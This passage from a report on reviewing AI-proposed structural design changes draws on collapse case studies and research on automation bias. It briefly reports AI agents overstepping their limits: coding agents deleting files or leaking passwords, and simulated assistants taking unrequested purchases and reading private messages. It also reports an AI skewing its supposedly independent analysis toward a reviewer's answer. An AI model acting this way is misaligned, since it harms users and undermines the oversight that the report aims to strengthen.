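On 15 March 2018, a 53-metre concrete span of an unfinished footbridge fell onto a road at Florida International University in Miami. One worker and five people in vehicles died. *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, identifies the probable cause as errors in FIGG Bridge Engineers' design calculations. It lists an inadequate peer review by another firm, Louis Berger, as a contributing cause.

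The span was a truss with a single row of sloping and vertical members between the deck and a concrete canopy. It failed near the north end, where one sloping member pushed outwards against its joint with the deck. FIGG's estimate of the force acting to slide the member off the deck was about 46% too low, and its estimate of the joint's resistance was about 20% too high. FIGG provided about 31 cm² of reinforcing steel across the joint, and the investigators roughly estimated that the joint needed another 84 cm².

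Part of the error came from using a safety factor in the wrong direction. The bridge's weight pressed the joint together, which helped it resist sliding. When weight helps, a cautious designer assumes less of it, and the US bridge code has a factor of 0.90 for this. FIGG used 1.25, the factor for weight that does harm. The larger number looks conservative, and a checker who only confirmed that it was in the code would have passed it.

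One of FIGG's computer models had also given a much more accurate figure for the sliding force at this joint, about 8,900 kN, but the firm designed the joint with results from two other models, which gave less than half as much. The NTSB could not determine why. Anyone who compared the results of all the models would have seen the discrepancy without making a new calculation.

Florida's transport department required an independent firm to review a bridge of this type. FIGG had first planned to use another of its own offices. Louis Berger then offered to do the review, including an analysis of the joints, for $110,000 in ten weeks. After FIGG received lower bids, Louis Berger cut its price to $61,000 and its time to seven weeks, but the written scope did not change.

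Louis Berger's engineer modelled the finished bridge as a whole and calculated the forces in the members, but did not check the joints or the stages of construction. He told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that the budget and time for this were not agreed. The firm still signed and sealed certificates stating that the plans complied with state and federal requirements.

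Louis Berger was not qualified for this work either. The transport department had rejected its application for this category in 2013, but the department's website mistakenly listed it as qualified, and neither FIGG nor the department checked further. ENR's *Errors by FIGG Led to Bridge Collapse* reported that Louis Berger said the contract limited its role and that a highly qualified engineer had led the review. It also reported that FIGG disputed the findings against it. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had revised the contract's scope of work.

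The peer review's detection rate for errors in the joints was zero, however good the engineer's work on the members was. In the formula, the review multiplied the number of surviving joint errors by 1, leaving it unchanged. A manager who had counted the certificate as a check that catches 70% of errors would have greatly underestimated how many remained in the joints.

Even a small check of the joints would probably have exposed the problem. After the collapse, federal engineers analysed 11 groups of joints and found that 4 could not carry the required load. A reviewer who picked two of the 11 groups at random and calculated them correctly would have had a 62% chance of finding at least one that was too weak. Checking three would have raised the chance to 79%.

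The checks failed again after the bridge began to crack. Cracks at the joint that later failed grew to more than 40 times the width engineers normally accept in reinforced concrete. On the morning of the collapse, FIGG presented a plan to retighten the steel rods in the sloping member. Its engineer of record considered this a return to an earlier condition of the bridge, not a design change, which would have required an independent review. The bridge collapsed while workers were retightening the rods. The NTSB disagreed with the engineer and concluded that the plan was a design change that needed both a review and a seal.

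The builder, the inspecting firm, the university and the transport department all knew about the cracks, and none of them closed the road. In a separate statement, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, wrote that they seemed to have reasoned that "if the EOR [engineer of record] says it's OK, it must be OK". If Landsberg is right, all four relied on the engineer's opinion that the bridge was safe instead of forming their own.

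### Champlain Towers South

An error that gets past every check can stay in a building for decades. Champlain Towers South, a block of flats in Surfside, Florida, was 40 years old when most of it collapsed on 24 June 2021 and killed 98 people. NIST (2026) concluded that the failure most likely began about three weeks before the collapse, where a garage column met the concrete slab of the pool deck.

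NIST hired a structural design firm to check the original design independently against the codes of its time and current ones. The firm found many places in the pool deck and part of the parking deck where the slab or its connections to the columns were too weak under both sets of codes. In some places the design provided less than half the strength the original code required, which is a utilisation above 2.0 in this report's terms.

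The builders then made the slab weaker than the drawings showed. The top layer of steel lay about 50 mm below the surface instead of 19 mm. The bars near the columns were 20% to 40% further apart than specified, and over one column only two bars ran in each direction instead of four. NIST reports that no available records show whether the design engineer approved these changes or whether inspectors saw them.

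Without those records, nobody can tell which check failed, or whether anyone checked at all. The engineer may have approved the wider spacing after a calculation, approved it without one, or never heard of it. Each would call for a different remedy, which is a practical reason to keep approval records for the life of a building.

NIST's investigators attribute most of the lack of margin to the original design and construction. In its news release, NIST (2026) also mentions limitations in the codes of the day, corrosion and loads added later.

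The later loads included large planters that were not on the design drawings, and new paving that contractors laid on sand over the old surface during repairs in 1996 and 1997. As with the Hyatt's rods, comparing the deck before and after that work would not have shown that the deck was already too weak. Recalculating the deck's strength against the code in 1996 would have given the owners about 25 years' warning.

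## How automation bias weakens approval

The survival formula for unsafe changes assumes that engineers check an AI's proposals as carefully as a colleague's. Automation bias can undermine that assumption, because people tend to check a tool less when it is usually right. They are then more likely to miss its errors, and two people can sign a change that neither has properly checked.

### How the bias works

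Engineers have limited time, so they focus on work where errors seem likely. After a design tool has produced 50 correct beams, checking the 51st seems like a waste of an hour, so they check the contractor's drawings or a new colleague's work instead. This is sensible on average, but it means the tool's rare errors get the least scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that people may overlook signs of an error or believe the system's judgement is better than their own.

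Checking also takes effort, and rejecting a proposal takes more effort than approving it. An engineer can accept a beam with one click, but rejecting it means finding the drawings, repeating the calculation and explaining the delay to a project manager. According to Bengio and colleagues, a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts automation bias.

The tool's answer can also act as an anchor, a first number that pulls later estimates towards it. Suppose a checker working only from the drawings would roughly estimate the altered beam's utilisation at 1.09. If they see the tool's figure of 0.95 first, they may take 1.09 for their own mistake and adjust an assumption until the two figures agree.

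### Accepting wrong advice and missing what the tool did not flag

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person accepts wrong output, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

Suppose an AI models the ends of the example beam as fully fixed, cuts the section by a third and reports a utilisation of 0.93. The drawings show that the connections let the ends rotate, so the true utilisation is 1.39. A checker who accepts 0.93 despite the drawings makes an error of commission.

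As an example of an error of omission, suppose the tool flags 12 beams in a frame. The checker reviews all 12 thoroughly and approves the frame. But the tool does not check connections, and one connection now has four bolts instead of six. Every statement in the tool's output was correct, but the checker treated the lack of a warning as a pass.

Errors of omission are arguably harder to guard against in an approval chain. A second signer can recalculate a wrong utilisation shown on the page, but has nothing to question when a warning is missing.

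### Experiments with medical experts

Medicine has some of the clearest evidence, because researchers can show doctors images for which the right answer is known. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several such experiments, including one by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The researchers wrote a suggested rating for each mammogram and presented it as the output of a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

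| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The first column includes any help the radiologists got from correct suggestions, so the table does not show how well they would have done alone. The conditions were also artificial, because no patient depended on the answers and, as Sánchez points out, 12 errors in 40 is far more than doctors see from systems in clinical use. The experiment shows that experts can follow bad advice in their own field, but the percentages do not apply to a hospital, still less to a design office.

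Another study in the same review measured errors of omission. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose cases the AI got wrong. But the result is relevant to any design tool that highlights problem members, because the highlighting may reduce the attention people give to everything else.

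Knowing about AI's weaknesses does not fully protect people. In a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those given language model advice with planted errors reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered advice. The trial had no group without the course, so the course may still have reduced the harm. In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to a trusted source, which also affects a second signer who sees a respected colleague's signature.

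Rosbach and colleagues used a real AI model instead of invented suggestions. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI's estimate on screen. In each round, the experts assessed half of the images under a ten-second countdown. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum that a common DNA test needs. This resembles a code check, which mainly tests whether the utilisation is above or below 1.00.

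In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, the expert went from right to wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Rosbach and colleagues report this share, about 7%, as the rate of automation bias. In another 29, a correct estimate helped the expert go from wrong to right. These 67 changes produced a net loss of nine right answers at the threshold, even though the AI made the experts more accurate overall. Their average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it.

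The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert had started out wrong, so the chance that bad advice overturns a good judgement must be higher. However, people who estimate the same image twice will sometimes cross the threshold without any advice, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how often this happens.

The study also measured anchoring. In a statistical model of the final estimates, experts gave nearly equal weight to their own first estimate (0.55) and the AI's (0.44). With the same weights, an engineer whose rough estimate was 1.09 and who saw 0.95 from the AI would arrive at about 1.02, close enough to the limit to be tempted to round it down. Under the countdown, the AI's weight rose to 0.48. Experts changed right answers to wrong ones no more often then, but when they did, their average error was 28 points instead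 of 19. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Experts also felt more confident with the AI's help and relied on it more when they felt confident, so an approver's confidence is a poor test of whether they have checked enough.

### When correcting the tool takes work

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on this question, in which 2,784 online workers were asked to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Each person saw ten figures, including some errors the researchers had introduced. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to correct it.

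People who had to enter the right figure marked fewer figures as wrong and accepted more errors. Bengio and colleagues cite this as evidence of automation bias, but the effect was small, and the extra work also made people less likely to reject correct figures. Overall accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues allowed for other factors. The similar accuracy is not very reassuring for structural approval, because accepting an unsafe beam is much worse than questioning a sound one. A procedure that requires an engineer to justify each rejection in writing, but not each acceptance, encourages the more dangerous error.

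The type of error made a much larger difference. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. There were only ten tables, so these percentages depend heavily on a few examples. Still, the pattern suggests a checker might notice a live load of 51 kN/m where the drawings give 15, but miss a support that the AI has modelled wrongly.

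About 1,200 of the participants had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more of its errors and were less accurate. A firm that appoints its keenest AI user as checker may be choosing someone who will miss more errors. However, this is weak grounds for choosing an engineer, because the finding is a correlation among online workers.

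Two other results went against what the researchers expected. A bonus for the most accurate 10% did not improve accuracy. The bonus was only 75 pence, too small to show whether the threat of losing a licence would make an engineer more careful. But if people miss an error because they do not understand the rule behind it, neither a bonus nor a threat will help much. Whether the first three AI figures were all right or all wrong also made no difference. This conflicts with research cited by Bengio and colleagues, which found that people's early experience of a system strongly shaped how they later used it. Three examples may be too few to change an opinion, whereas an engineer may work with the same tool for years.

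### Approving what an AI agent does

An engineer who oversees an AI agent often approves actions instead of checking a finished answer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant took 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

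In one group, 34 people approved or refused every action individually. They approved 94% of the required actions and 40% of the out-of-scope actions they saw (96 of 238), so they were not approving everything blindly. Each decision took about eight seconds on average.

In a second group, an AI model first let some harmless actions through and sent the rest to the user, including all seven out-of-scope ones. People in that group approved 46% of the out-of-scope actions. People in the last group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They mostly chose "ask", and then approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions that the software referred to them. That figure leaves out actions that people had banned with "never", so it partly reflects the choices of more permissive users. Yan compared the three designs as wholes, so he can't say which feature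 caused the difference. Participants in all three groups reported a similar, high sense of control, so asking engineers whether they feel in control of a tool would not show how many out-of-scope changes they approve.

Not all of these approvals were mistakes in the ordinary sense. In the group that decided case by case, 88% approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, probably because it seemed helpful, while only 21% let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling. An engineer who asks an AI to lighten some roof beams may likewise accept an unrequested change to a column because it looks useful, even though nobody has considered what else depends on that column.

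### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of care that comes from answering too many requests. It is distinct from automation bias, which depends on how much people trust the source, and a design office whose AI tool proposes many changes can easily have both.

If 5 of every 100 proposed changes are unsafe, an engineer who approves all of them unread will be right 95 times. Wrong approvals seldom have immediate consequences, since a beam with a utilisation of 1.09 will usually carry its everyday load for years. Each uneventful approval makes it seem less necessary to check the next change carefully.

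Software developers have already met this problem with AI coding agents. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of these agents misusing their access to files. Some agents had erased whole drives or leaked passwords. In 105 of the reports, weak review by users contributed to the misuse. In 80 of those, the user had set the software to approve actions automatically, known as "YOLO mode" (for "you only live once"). In 31, the approval request gave the user too little information to judge it. A few reports had both problems.

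Zhong and colleagues explain that users accept the risk of automatic approval because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in a session. Many requests show the agent's command but not its effect on the files. In one report, approving a routine-looking command to run a setup script would have authorised whatever code the script contained. In another, a user turned off deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

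These reports can't show how often approval fails, because people publish accounts of disasters and flaws but not of the requests they sensibly refused, and only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm. Neither Zhong and colleagues nor Yan tested fatigue directly by measuring whether the same person approves more bad actions after 200 requests than after 20. The reports do show that people respond to too many requests by switching the requests off.

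In 83% of the reports that recorded when users noticed the damage, they noticed it at once. An engineer who approves a weak structural connection may never find out, and so may not learn to be more careful, as a developer does the day files vanish.

### Evidence from engineering

None of these experiments tested practising structural engineers. The evidence closest to structural design is very limited and comes from students. *Evaluating Student Concept Mastery through Critical Analysis of AI-Generated Engineering Mechanics Solutions* (Rape, 2026) reports a pilot in a strength-of-materials course at Pennsylvania State University. In two exams, 24 students solved some problems themselves and judged AI-written solutions to other problems. They knew that a solution might contain errors but not how many.

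The students averaged 21.2 points out of 25 when judging AI solutions and 19.1 on ordinary problems. The two scores are not directly comparable, because they measure different skills and come from different marking schemes. According to Rape, judging a solution may be easier for weak students, who can at least comment on it even when they could not have started the problem themselves.

Students who judged a solution scored lower than those who solved the problem themselves on only one of eight topics: stress concentration, the way stress builds up around a hole or notch. The solution they judged contained a fundamental flaw instead of the smaller errors Rape had planned. Those who judged it averaged 18.0, while those who solved the problem averaged 21.3. With about 12 students in each group, the difference could be due to chance, but it fits the finding of Beck and colleagues that people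 catch slips more easily than errors of understanding.

The study did not measure automation bias, because it did not compare the same students' judgement with and without AI output. Students whose exam question tells them to look for errors are also much more alert than an engineer who has a deadline and no particular reason to be suspicious.

In an example in the study's appendix, Rape asked the AI to solve a problem about a beam held up by two rods, to include some errors, and to list them separately. The list is wrong in two places. Its first "error" is an equation with every sign reversed, which changes nothing. Another item concerns the cross-section of the rods, which the solution treats as a square instead of a circle. The list gives the resulting stresses as about 1.27 times too large. They are actually about a fifth too small, so the rods look safer than they are. The mistake in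 direction is easy to miss because the ratio is correct and the sentence sounds authoritative.

NSPE's Case 24-2 adds little, because the opinion does not show whether the engineer's cursory review of the AI-drafted plans came from trust in the tool, lack of time or the loss of a mentor. Structural engineers probably have some automation bias, but these studies do not establish how much.

### Evidence that the bias is weaker, or runs the other way

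Experts may be less susceptible to automation bias than these experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found nine studies that reported the bias and four that did not. All four that did not had tested experts on tasks from their own work. Most of the nine had tested online workers, or experts on unfamiliar tasks, and the few that tested experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence. Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that much of the reported bias comes from participants who had no reason to review the AI's recommendations properly.

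This is a serious objection to applying results from online workers to engineers. But there are few studies, they differ in many ways besides their participants, and a study can miss a real effect. The radiologists in the mammography experiment were also experts doing a familiar type of task, and many followed wrong suggestions. They may have done so partly because their ratings had no consequences, an explanation in line with Ziadeh and Knoche's argument.

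Training may also help. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice presented as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets changed their answer in 14% of cases and the public in 23%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in the advice more closely matched its reliability.

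The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct in the practice rounds against 52% for the public, so they needed advice less. They followed advice more often when the researchers described its source as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a strength, and it would be sensible outside the experiment, but the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so the description did not indicate its accuracy. An engineer who becomes less careful because a vendor calls its tool "validated" may be making the same mistake.

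People can also rely on AI too little. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with or without access to the language model GPT-4. Those with access scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians with access evidently did not use much of the help the model could have provided. Kahn and colleagues recount that in 1988 the combat system on the warship USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that output and shot the aircraft down. An engineer makes the same kind of error by ignoring a verifier's correct warning because its last ten were false alarms.

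AI can help people find more problems when it is used properly. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found in breast screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to a specific spot that a person can inspect quickly, and least when it supplies a conclusion that takes as much work to check as to reach. This remains a hypothesis, but it fits structural design well. An engineer can inspect a connection that a tool flags for having too few bolts, but may stop checking a frame once the tool declares it adequate.

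### What weaker checking does to an approval chain

The survival formula shows how much a fall in detection rates could matter. With 5 unsafe changes in every 100 and two independent checks that each find 70%, 0.45 unsafe changes get through. If automation bias halves both rates to 35%, the result is:

5 × (1 − 0.35) × (1 − 0.35) = 2.1

Almost five times as many unsafe changes now receive two signatures. If one in three of these approved unsafe changes eventually causes a member to fail, as assumed earlier, the added risk per change rises from about the ASCE 7 target to nearly five times that target.

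These figures are illustrative, as no study has measured a fall from 70% to 35% among structural engineers. A halving is plausible because in the two breast-imaging experiments, the score of the very experienced radiologists and the detection rate of the screening readers both fell by about 45%. However, those experiments included far more AI errors than normal practice would. The number of changes that both checkers miss could also exceed 2.1, because two checkers who trust the same tool tend to miss the same changes.

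### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

A better AI tool makes fewer errors, but each remaining error becomes harder to find. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. A checker who last found an error six months ago doesn't expect one today. The remaining errors may also be harder to recognize, because developers will probably remove the obvious ones first.

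Checkers may also lose skill. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for bowel growths that can turn into cancer. They found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of examinations done without AI in the three months afterwards. The two periods may have differed in other ways, so this is only an early warning. If engineers react similarly, a firm that relies on hand calculation as its second check may find its engineers have become worse at it.

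Total risk can still fall, because it depends on both how many errors the AI makes and the share that people miss. The table applies the formula to some illustrative cases, with two independent checks at the same detection rate.

| Unsafe changes per 100 proposed | Detection rate of each check | Share of unsafe changes that survive | Survivors per 100 proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70% | 9% | 0.45 |
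| 5 | 35% | 42% | 2.1 |
| 2 | 35% | 42% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 35% | 42% | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 64% | 0.32 |

The checkers let through 9% of the unsafe changes in the first row and almost two-thirds in the last, yet fewer reach the building in the last row. A partial improvement in the AI can be dangerous. In the row with 2 unsafe changes per 100, the AI makes 60% fewer errors than in the first row, but the checkers catch such a smaller share of them that nearly twice as many reach the building.

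A better tool therefore reduces the risk only if its error rate falls faster than the share of errors that people miss rises. Below 0.45 unsafe changes per 100, the risk is lower than in the first row even if nobody checks anything. But a firm can use that argument only if it knows its AI's true error rate. It cannot learn this from its checkers' findings, because a checker who finds nothing in 500 changes may have a nearly perfect tool or may have stopped looking.

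The number of unsafe changes approved also depends on the number of proposals. If a better tool lowers unsafe approvals from 0.45 to 0.42 per 100 proposals but leads a firm to review 5,000 proposals a year instead of 1,000, unsafe approvals rise from 4.5 to 21 a year.

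## Arranging and testing review so that it finds errors

To address automation bias, a firm can have the checker form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, and it can plant known errors to measure how many the approval chain catches.

### The order of work

Take the altered beam once more. The AI reports a utilisation of 0.95, but at the client's load of 15 kN/m the true figure is 1.09. A checker would review it in this order:

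1. *Estimate.* The checker receives the drawings, the client's load and the proposed section, but no utilisation from the AI or the verifier, and writes down a rough figure.
2. *Calculate.* The checker works out the utilisation by hand or with different software, taking the inputs from the drawings and not from the AI's file. The result is 288 ÷ 263.9 = 1.09.
3. *Compare.* The review software now reveals the rest of the approval record, including the AI's 0.95. The checker traces any difference above, say, 0.03 to its cause, which here is the lower live load.
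4. *Give reasons.* To accept a change, the checker records their own figure, the source of each input and the cause of any difference. "Checked, OK" isn't enough.
5. *Stop.* After a set number of changes, the software closes the queue until the next day.

The daily limit has the least evidence behind it, because no experiment has established when engineers' checking starts to deteriorate. A firm can start by basing the limit on how long a proper check takes. If the first four steps need 45 minutes and an engineer has five hours a day for checking, the limit is six changes, and any more that the AI produces wait.

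The written reasons have somewhat better support. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists steps that have made people rely less on wrong AI advice, including having them state why they accept or reject it. Researchers call these steps cognitive forcing because they interrupt a quick decision and make the person think. Most of the experiments concern a different step, deciding before seeing the AI's answer.

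### Does deciding first work?

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the highest-carbohydrate ingredient. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the advice.

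When the AI was wrong, people without any AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, and people given its advice with an explanation did so 8% of the time. The three forcing designs raised this to 27%, reversing a little under half of the drop. Their results did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than a simple delay. People also tended to like and trust the more protective designs less, which suggests that a firm should not choose its review software by asking engineers which version they prefer.

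The effect was smaller in the best test with experts. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 kinds of finding in each of 40 dog X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's opinion from the start, and the other eight saw it only after recording their own. Those who saw it from the start reported 71% of the findings the AI had flagged, while those who decided first reported 65%. Deciding first took no more time overall.

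On the findings with the clearest right answers, the radiologists who decided first were correct more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less often when it was right (94% against 96%). These differences are uncertain because there were so few participants, but they suggest a trade-off that suits structural approval, where following a wrong AI is much worse than doubting a correct one.

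The study also found a weakness in deciding first. The radiologists who did so changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's, about 5% of the cases in which they had disagreed with it. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed. An engineer who has written down 0.90 may similarly dismiss a correct 1.05 from the verifier. The third step therefore requires the checker to find the cause of any difference. If they can't, a second engineer should repeat the calculation.

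In other trials, deciding first made no difference or led to slightly worse results. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 physicians difficult cases. Those who consulted the AI first scored 85%, those who decided before consulting it scored 82%, and physicians without AI scored 75%. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but on final diagnoses and next steps the group that saw the AI first scored significantly higher, by about 9 points. The AI alone scored around 90%, so most of its advice was good and the trial had little chance to show whether deciding first protects against bad advice.

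Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI seemed to adjust its "independent" analysis to the physician's answer, even though it was instructed to analyse the case first. Anchoring can therefore affect the AI as well as the human reviewer. The review software should withhold the checker's estimate from any AI system until it has given its own answer, since telling the AI to ignore the estimate may not work.

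*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative AI conversations, cites a psychiatry experiment in which 373 people judged patients' risk of violence. Three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking. In a related practice, forensic examiners look at the most relevant evidence first and the potentially biasing context later, but *Bias is persistent* notes a lack of empirical studies of it.

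Deciding first is still worth adopting for structural changes. It takes little extra work, and an engineer, unlike a radiologist, can confirm the right answer for a utilisation ratio with a second calculation. An independent calculation is probably the stronger protection, but none of these experiments tested one.

### Explanations, warnings, training and accountability

Explanations often fail because people take them as a sign of competence and do not examine them. Explanations that make an answer easier to check are the exception mentioned earlier, and *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants that support it. For a beam, an explanation like "load 36 kN/m, from drawing S-104, note 3", which an engineer can confirm in a minute, is therefore likely to be more useful than a paragraph about efficient use of steel.

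Warnings help a little, and their wording matters. In three experiments in a medical setting, Vicente and Matute found that stressing the risk of error reduced the AI's influence on people's decisions (*Warning people about the risk of AI error*). A notice that the tool gets 5 beams in 100 wrong may therefore work better than one that calls it 95% accurate. But a warning that makes people distrust all the tool's advice equally doesn't help them find which five beams are wrong.

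Training has a mixed record. The 20-hour AI course described earlier did not fully protect physicians from planted errors. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) randomly assigned physicians to diagnose a case with or without an exercise meant to counter bias. The exercise did not improve their accuracy, although they believed it had worked. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) concludes that mental health experts who assess people for the courts need external procedures because self-awareness is not enough. Training could do harm if it leaves engineers feeling immune to automation bias and the firm then drops a procedural step.

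Accountability can help, depending on what people must account for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), participants did a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Those who knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. By contrast, Beck and colleagues' small bonus for accuracy had no effect. A firm that judges checkers mainly by how quickly they return work should expect them to prioritize speed.

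### When the AI declines to answer

If wrong advice does so much damage, an AI might do better to give none when it is unsure. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) with 259 clinicians, who treated written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have none, some or all of three conditions (pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease), so each case required three decisions.

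The clinicians first treated three patients without AI, then six more with it. One group saw all of the AI's predictions, including the wrong ones. For the other group, the researchers replaced every wrong prediction, and a few right ones, with a message saying that the model deferred to the clinician. The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was withheld or would have been.

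| | No AI | AI's prediction shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Abstention removed almost all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that an abstention did not indicate whether the patient had the condition, yet many seem to have treated it as "probably not". In an exploratory analysis, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools at work and by 2 among those who had. The two groups differed in other ways, such as age and profession, so experience may not be the cause.

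An engineer who reads "floor vibration: not checked" between a dozen passed checks in an approval record may make the same inference as the clinicians. The record must show the gap clearly, but that may not be enough. It is safer for the software to block signing until a named engineer has addressed each gap, in this case by entering a vibration calculation or a reason why the floor doesn't need one.

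### A second AI as checker

An AI checker can read all 400 revisions made in a week, including the parts a deterministic verifier can't process, such as the client's letters and the notes on drawings. It might notice that a letter about a 12 kN/m load refers to the third floor while the beam is on the fourth. Whether this check is independent depends on what the checker has in common with the AI that proposed the revisions.

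Two models that learned from similar text may misread a code clause in the same way. Even very different models will agree on a wrong answer if both take the span from the same wrong file. Suppose an AI design tool proposes five unsafe changes, two of which come from a wrong input that the AI checker also uses. The checker finds 90% of the other three but only 10% of those two, so on average it finds 2.9 of the five, or 58%. Of the 2.1 it misses, 1.8 come from the shared input, and running the checker again would find hardly any of them. A human who reviews the changes after the AI checker should therefore spend the time tracing inputs to their sources.

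AI checkers also show something like automation bias. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked language models to look for security flaws in short pieces of code and gave each model notes from an analysis tool. Some notes contained a false assurance that a missing safety check was present, and others contained a false alarm that an existing check was missing. The study covered 16,572 audits by 11 model configurations from four Chinese vendors.

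In five of the 11 configurations, false assurances significantly reduced the share of real flaws the model found, by 11 to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same code. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and sometimes improved it, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. One model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When asked directly whether each note was true, that model refuted the two kinds about equally often (79% and 76%), so it could recognise most false assurances but usually did not check them unless asked.

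Auditing improved when the model first checked each claim in the notes against the code in a separate run, and the auditing run then received a list of the refuted claims. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model's accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, which was not statistically significant. Deleting all assurances from the notes did not help. Rewording them as claims to verify raised one model's accuracy by 18 points in a first test, but the gain shrank to 7 points on new code and could have been chance.

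In a structural review, a false assurance would be a line in the AI's report such as "end connections adequate". An AI checker that reads it may move on without checking the connections. The firm should send each such claim to the verifier first. If the verifier can't test a claim, the firm should give a separate AI run the drawings and that single question, and then send the claim to a person. The study's result may not transfer exactly, since reviewing code differs from reviewing structures and the study tested no models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

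The Institution of Structural Engineers' *Calculation models* says that language models cannot currently be relied on as independent checkers because they lack the experience and judgment to recognise subtle but serious errors. It allows designers to use them to spot omissions in their own work. Once the designer issues the work for review, a competent chartered or licensed engineer has to check it and accept responsibility.

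For the two most demanding UK highway check categories, 2 and 3, the designer must also record which language model they used under the guidance, and the checker may not use the same model or any tool built on it. Many firms' own tools are wrappers around a commercial model, and two products with different names may share one, so both firms have to find out which models their tools use before the check starts.

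IStructE also advises checkers to treat calculations that a model helped to produce as they would a graduate's work, to confirm in the code itself that the cited clauses and equations exist, and to test the results of any analysis with simplified calculations. It tells designers to ask for one aspect of a design at a time, such as the bending strength of a beam, and to leave the calculating to people. That last piece of advice reflects the technology of June 2025. Models have improved greatly since, but greater capability does not make a copy of a model a more independent check on that model's work.

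### Keeping engineers able to check

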